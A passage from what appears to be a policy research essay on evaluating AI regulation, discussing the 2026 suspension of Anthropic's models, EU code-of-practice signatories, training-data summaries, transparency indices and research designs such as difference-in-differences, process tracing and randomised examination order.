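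The order applied to foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026), explaining that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A comparison between Europe and the United States would therefore show no difference in access to Fable 5 and could wrongly suggest that the order had no effect. A before-and-after comparison would have almost no baseline, since the public had used the model for only three days. Access returned worldwide on 1 July, after about 19 days.

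The episode also changed the product in every country. The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reported that it blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Every user got the same stricter version, so comparing regions would not reveal either effect. Government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could examine both effects because they tested both the old and new safeguards.

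Mythos 5 returned unevenly. On 26 June the US government allowed its release to more than 100 companies and institutions, which Fatimah (2026) describes as American in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement only for organisations on an approved list and their foreign employees. This created a difference in access between American and European organisations, but officials had chosen the American ones because they trusted them, and such organisations probably had better security than most before they received the model.

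The benefits would also be hard to confine to one country. If an American company used Mythos 5 to find a flaw in an operating system, and the system's maker fixed it for everyone, European hospitals that never had the model would become safer too. Comparing successful attacks in the two regions would then understate the benefit of access, although counting the flaws each organisation found would avoid much of the problem.

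OpenAI's models would not have made a clean comparison for these weeks either. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. Its count of zero delays in early 2026 covers public releases, not models offered only to selected organisations. Europeans' access to those models has depended partly on negotiation. Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency* reported that in May OpenAI agreed to give European partners its GPT-5.5-Cyber model, while Anthropic's Mythos remained closed to most governments. European Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to ask for access to Mythos, and a spokesperson for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency,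 said Anthropic had offered it but the two sides were still agreeing the conditions, according to The Next Web.

The American order then interrupted those plans. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reported that ENISA learned it would no longer get the model, while some earlier users kept their access. Those users presumably had the April version, since Anthropic had disabled Mythos 5 for everyone.

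Techzine reported that ENISA received Mythos 5 after a wait of about three months, but not the newer Mythos 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners when it made Fable 5.1 generally available on 1 September. A dataset that recorded ENISA's wait as a European regulatory delay would be wrong about at least part of it, because an American order had withdrawn the offer. The rest of the wait was spent on negotiations, and neither side had made the sticking points public.

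## Comparisons between developers, models and legal duties

Researchers can estimate what people lose without a model by studying places where a service is blocked or released late. These cases reveal much less about whether a law makes developers test or secure their models better, because developers usually do that work once for all markets. To estimate that effect, researchers can compare developers, models or individual practices instead of countries. Each of these designs relies on an assumption about how companies respond to the law, rather than the assumption that some country is unaffected by it.

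### Developers with more or less to lose in the EU

A developer that earns much of its revenue in the EU has more reason to obey EU law than one that earns little there. Researchers can use this difference even if the law binds every developer. For example, an outside auditor could score the security of one developer of each kind before and after a new EU duty takes effect.

| | EU share of revenue | Score before | Score after | Change |
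|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 30% | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| Developer B | 10% | 50 | 58 | +8 |

Developer A has 20 percentage points more exposure than developer B and improved by 4 points more. Extending that linear relationship to a developer with no EU revenue gives an improvement of 6 points, which the researcher treats as the improvement that would have happened without the duty. The estimated effect of the duty is then 6 points for A and 2 for B.

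This design assumes that both scores would have changed equally without the duty, and that the duty's effect grows in proportion to EU revenue. The second assumption is doubtful, because a developer must meet the same duties whether it sells to a thousand Europeans or a million. If A and B both complied fully, both scores would rise by the same amount, and the researcher would estimate the effect as zero.

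Fines further complicate the comparison, because the maximum depends on worldwide turnover. If A and B each have a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, which is a tenth of A's European revenue but almost a third of B's. B therefore has more to fear from a fine relative to its European revenue, but it would also lose less by leaving the European market.

The best available data on exposure come from compliance with the duty to publish a summary of a model's training data. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that researchers at Trinity College Dublin found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and others had recently released models. This is consistent with companies paying less attention to European law when they do little business in Europe.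 It could equally reflect weak enforcement, because the AI Office would find it harder to collect a fine from a company with few assets in Europe.

### Who signed the code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, so signatories look like a treatment group and non-signatories like a comparison group.

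About 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (Kroet, 2025, Euronews). In September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) listed 21 full signatories.

| Position in September 2026 | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and 14 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
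| Not on the list | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney, AI21 Labs and others |

Comparing these groups does not measure the effect of the AI Act, because the Act binds all of them if they offer their models in the EU. The European Commission expects non-signatories to show compliance by other means, such as comparing their own measures with the code's. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and model access. xAI declined the transparency chapter but has published a training-data summary. Maynard, a blogger who collected the published summaries, lists Meta among the companies that report training on images, audio and video.

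The comparison therefore estimates the effect of signing, which could be positive or negative. Suppose the Act raises signatories' safety scores by 10 points and non-signatories' by 12, because the AI Office watches non-signatories more closely. The comparison gives an estimate of −2 points, although the Act has improved both groups' scores.

Companies also choose whether to sign the code. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes xAI as supporting AI safety but calling the copyright provisions an over-reach. Companies are presumably most willing to sign commitments they already meet or plan to meet. Signatories can also withdraw at any time. If a developer leaves because it finds the code expensive to follow, the average conduct of the remaining signatories will improve without any company changing what it does.

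### What signatories' scores reveal

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information they could disclose about their models. Signatories of the code, including xAI, scored 11.2 points higher on average than non-signatories. But Wan and colleagues believe the code had not yet affected how much companies disclosed, because it came out halfway through their work and the Commission could not yet impose fines. If they are right, the gap reflects existing differences between the companies that chose to sign and those that did not.

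The gap also depends on one or two companies. The published averages imply a mean of about 45 for the eight signatories and 34 for the five others. Without IBM, a signatory that scored 95, the gap shrinks to about 4 points. Also excluding AI21 Labs, a non-signatory that scored 66, widens it to about 12.

Comparing changes in scores instead of levels would remove permanent differences between companies, but the earlier trends were far from parallel. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, Google's score fell by 6 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. A difference-in-differences comparison of Google with Meta would therefore show a gain of 23 points from the code, while comparing Mistral, which also signed, with Meta would show a loss of 8. Neither number can be an effect of the code if the code had not yet influenced disclosure.

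Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, a comparison of language models for German public authorities, found a much smaller gap. Across 39 models, those from signatories averaged 27.6 out of 42 for documentation and the rest averaged 26.3. The groups differed more on individual topics:

| Topic | Signatories' models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Use and deployment | 63.0% | 46.8% |
| Training and data | 45.1% | 51.2% |
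| Compute and energy | 5.6% | 16.7% |

Dalerci and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to the kinds of company in each group. Signatories mostly sell access to their models and need rules for customers, while the other group contains more developers that publish their weights and so have to explain how their models are built. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, came out before the code existed. All 18 models in the signatory group come from four companies, so the comparison includes only four decisions to sign.

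Earlier voluntary commitments attracted a similar selection of companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) graded 16 companies on commitments made from July 2023 onwards, and found that earlier signatories generally did better. The six highest scorers, including Meta, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Meta's refusal to sign the EU code is therefore poor evidence that it was already careless about safety, and a researcher can't correct for selection simply by assuming that the more responsible companies signed.

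A better study would take the 2025 scores as a baseline and follow both groups from there. But Meta would not stay untreated for long. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September 2026 Meta joined Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others in an American commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. The EU code also calls for signatories to obtain independent evaluations when they can find qualified evaluators, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). If Meta now hires outside auditors, the gap between it and the EU signatories may close even if the code works as intended.

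### Models released before and after August 2025

The AI Act sets developers different deadlines depending on when a model reached the market. They must publish a training-data summary straight away for models released on or after 2 August 2025, but have until August 2027 for earlier models. Researchers could therefore compare models released shortly before and after the cut-off, including models from the same company.

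This requires that developers would have documented both sets of models equally well without the rule, and that they did not choose release dates to avoid the rule. OpenAI, at least, does not seem to have rushed GPT-5, which it released on 7 August 2025. Launching a week earlier would have given it two more years to publish a summary. But few frontier models come out within a few weeks of any given date, and widening the window brings in models from different generations.

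Another problem is that the fines did not begin until August 2026. Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) that GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's newest models had reached the EU without meaningful summaries. A comparison that winter would have found almost no summaries on either side of the cut-off, because the older models did not need them yet and developers of the newer ones had mostly not complied.

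| Date | Training-data summaries found |
|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 |
| 24 March 2026 | Summaries from 4 providers, all for small or open-source models |
| 7 August 2026 | 39, with another 20 thought to be missing |

The January count comes from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, the March count from the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026), and the August count from the AI Accountability Lab. All three involve the same research group, which makes them easier to compare. The number of summaries rose nearly eightfold in the seven months ending just after fines became possible, after barely changing in the first months of the duty. The prospect of fines is the most likely explanation, though some companies may have needed a year to prepare, and developers also released more models during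 that time.

If the 39 summaries and 20 gaps account for every model that needed a summary, compliance would be about two thirds. This figure is rough because developers group models differently. Google covered whole families of models in a single document, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for related models. Counting documents would make a company that writes five summaries for five models look five times as compliant as one that covers five models in a single document. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which needed its own only if it differs enough from Luna to count as a separate model.

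The published summaries were also rather poor. The researchers evaluated 38 of them and mostly gave a C for transparency and between a C-minus and a D for usefulness. No developer named the specific websites it had collected data from, although the Commission's template asks for them. A study would find a large effect of the duty if it recorded only whether a summary existed, but a much smaller one if it measured whether copyright holders could learn anything from it.

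### Required and voluntary practices in the same company

Comparing practices within a company removes many differences between companies, such as size, nationality and attitude to regulators. The researcher measures how much a practice changes once the law requires it, then subtracts the change in a similar practice that the law does not require.

Training data and computing power suit this design. The Act requires developers to publish information about their training data but lets them share information about the computing power used in training with regulators only. In the 2025 transparency index, companies disclosed on average 31 percent of the information Wan and colleagues looked for about data acquisition and 26 percent about computing power. If those figures rose to 51 and 31 percent in a later edition, the estimated effect of the publication duty would be (51 − 31) − (31 − 26) =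 15 percentage points.

The calculation assumes that the new duty does not affect what companies disclose about computing power. A company that has collected the computing figures for regulators might decide to publish them too, which would make the estimate too small. Or its lawyers might postpone other publications while they work on the training-data summary, which would make the estimate too large. If disclosure about computing power would otherwise have reached 36 percent, and data disclosure would have grown as quickly without the duty, the true effect is only 10 percentage points.

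Open models offer a similar comparison. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues explain that developers of free, open-source models without systemic risk need only a copyright policy and a training-data summary, and are exempt from the documentation duties that apply to closed models. A researcher could therefore compare a company's technical documentation for its open and closed models before and after August 2025. But programmers cannot easily use an open model without technical documentation, so a company may write it even without a legal duty. If its documentation for open models was already nearly complete, it would have little room to improve, and any progress on closed models would look like an effect of the law.

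*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides something close to a baseline for safety practices. The team at Oxford compared the third draft of the code with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the draft's safety and security measures, they found a relevant passage in the documents of at least five companies.

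This supports the view that much of the code follows existing practice. It also helps researchers decide where to look for an effect. If OpenAI already had a measure in July 2025, the code could at most keep it from dropping the measure later. The code is a more plausible cause when another company had no such measure then and adopted it in 2026. The baseline has two weaknesses. It records what companies wrote, which may differ from what their engineers did. Companies had also been reading drafts of the code for months by July 2025, so some of the passages may be early responses to it.

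### When developers respond to each other

Comparisons between developers also assume that regulating one does not affect the others. This is unlikely, because the companies compete for the same customers and watch each other's releases closely.

Some safety policies explicitly tie a developer's conduct to that of its competitors. A "marginal-risk" clause lets a developer consider relaxing its safeguards if a competitor goes ahead with an unsafe model, on the reasoning that holding back protects the public less once a similar danger is available elsewhere. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that a developer could use such a clause only in exceptional circumstances, with suitable evidence and procedures.

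Suppose an auditor would score two developers' safeguards at 50 if no law existed, and an EU duty would raise a developer's score to 70. Only one of them sells in the EU. The other stays at 50 and releases an unsafe model. The regulated developer then invokes its clause allowing weaker safeguards when a rival releases an unsafe model, and its score settles at 60. Comparing the two gives an effect of 10 points. A law covering both would have raised each score by 20, because neither developer would have had an unsafe rival to justify weaker safeguards. The comparison correctly measures the effect of a law that binds only one developer, but it shows only half the effect of a worldwide rule.

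Good practices can also spread between developers. The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical reports partly to help its members keep their voluntary commitments. Its members include Meta and five full signatories of the EU code, so a testing method that the signatories develop for the code could reach Meta through the forum. This would shrink the gap between Meta and the signatories, just as global compliance shrinks the gap between countries.

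Some evidence suggests that such spreading is limited, at least for transparency. In the 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received the same mark on 85 of the 100 items, but Meta matched each of the other scored forum members on fewer than 70. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the forum coordinates its members' disclosures. Safety methods may spread more easily than disclosures, though, because every company benefits from a better test and can use it without revealing a secret.

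### Tracing one decision

A researcher can also use dated documents and interviews to find out why a company made a particular choice. Social scientists call this process tracing. It needs no comparison group, but it needs evidence that would look different if the law had not mattered.

Public statements are often weak evidence that regulation changed a company's practices. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that OpenAI explained how its work matched the code just before fines became possible. A company could write such an account whether it had changed its practices or sorted existing ones under the code's headings.

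Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given evidence, shows how much the type of document matters. Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the Act caused a new security measure.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the Act was the cause | Chance if it was not | Updated probability that the Act was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release crediting the Act | 90% | 60% | 60% |
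| Memo showing that managers rejected the measure in 2024 and approved it in 2025 because of the Act | 40% | 4% | 91% |

The press release barely changes the researcher's mind, because a company has reason to please its regulator either way. The memo is harder to find but much more informative.

Wan and colleagues observe that Google's latest safety framework covers harmful manipulation, which the EU code names as a systemic risk. According to CSIS, American state laws on frontier AI do not cover large-scale manipulation, so they are unlikely to be why Google added it. Google's researchers might still have added the risk without the code. Earlier drafts of the framework and interviews with the people who wrote it could help establish whether the code prompted the change.

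Process tracing can miss a law's effect when the law deters people from proposing something. If engineers never suggest cutting a safety test because they know it would be illegal, researchers will find no rejected proposal. The method also explains one decision at a time, and showing that the Act caused a security measure doesn't establish how many thefts the measure prevented.

### What regulators could arrange in advance

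Most of these problems arise because nobody designed the rules with evaluation in mind. Regulators could create better comparisons, starting with the order in which they examine developers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The Office probably won't be able to examine every model in depth at once. If it chose the order at random, the developers still waiting would form a comparison group that neither they nor the Office had selected.

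A lottery that picks five of ten developers for early examination has 252 possible outcomes, so if the actual grouping gives a more extreme result than any other would, the p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004. A lottery that picks two of four developers has only six possible outcomes, so the p-value cannot fall below about 0.17. Lotteries would work better for duties that bind dozens of companies than for those that bind only the few with the most capable models. They would estimate the effect of examination rather than of the underlying duty, which would already apply to every developer. The Office should keep the order secret until shortly before each examination, because developers that know their date may prepare early.

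Regulators could require developers to log which features, filters and models differ between countries, when each difference began and why. Researchers now have to piece this together from announcements and their own tests. The transparency index already checks whether companies disclose regional differences in their policies on use and model behaviour, so they would be familiar with the idea. Such a log would have shown when OpenAI's EU watermark reached users, and whether a late release was due to the law or a shortage of servers.

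A public register of training-data summaries would be simpler still. Maynard points out that there is no official list, so finding out who has published a summary takes research. The AI Accountability Lab found some of them almost by accident, and a few of the 20 documents it counted as missing may exist on pages nobody has found.

Regulators and researchers should also agree on outcomes before a duty begins. Using the figures from Dalerci and colleagues, a supporter of the code could report that signatories did better on use and deployment, while a critic could report that they did worse on training data. Choosing the main outcome beforehand prevents this selective reporting, and that outcome should then stay the same. Of the 100 items in the 2025 transparency index, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged from the previous edition. The changes were reasonable because AI had advanced, but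 they make it difficult to tell whether companies became more secretive or the test became harder. A small core of unchanged items would solve most of this problem.

Finally, researchers need access that does not depend on a developer's goodwill. Seven companies submitted their own reports for the 2025 index, down from 14 the year before. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that outside evaluators may avoid embarrassing findings because they want access to the next model. The AI Office can already demand documents from developers. It could let vetted researchers study some of these documents under confidentiality rules, with a right to publish results the developer dislikes.

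### The objection to staggered duties

Regulators could go further and have the duties themselves start at different times for different developers. One objection is that this leaves some people without protection for the sake of research.

Delaying a duty for some developers can allow substantial harm. If the duty prevents 4 incidents per million users a year, and the late group of developers serves 100 million people, a six-month delay allows 200 preventable incidents. The study might eventually prevent more incidents than the delay allowed. If regulators learned from it how to prevent 5 incidents per million users a year instead of 4, and 400 million people used the regulated products, they would prevent 400 more incidents every year. But the people harmed during the delay would not necessarily be the ones who benefited later, and nobody would have asked for their consent.

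For duties meant to prevent catastrophes, the objection seems decisive. The harm from a single disaster during the delay could outweigh the value of anything researchers learned from the study. They would also be unlikely to learn much, because such events are too rare to compare between two small groups of developers. Regulators should apply these duties to all developers at once and randomise only the order of examinations.

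The case for staggering is stronger when regulators do not know which version of a duty works best. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California and the EU code set deadlines that vary with severity. A regulator could require every developer to report, but assign each one by lot to one of the two systems and see which produced more useful reports. There is currently little basis for saying which group would be worse off.

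Legislators also delay duties for reasons unrelated to research. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring by 16 months for every company, so the delay created no comparison within the EU. If half of the companies had started on the original date, researchers could have compared the two groups, and fewer people would have gone without protection. The companies that started early could fairly complain that their rivals had 16 months of lower costs, and a legislature would probably have to compensate them or limit the experiment to inexpensive duties.
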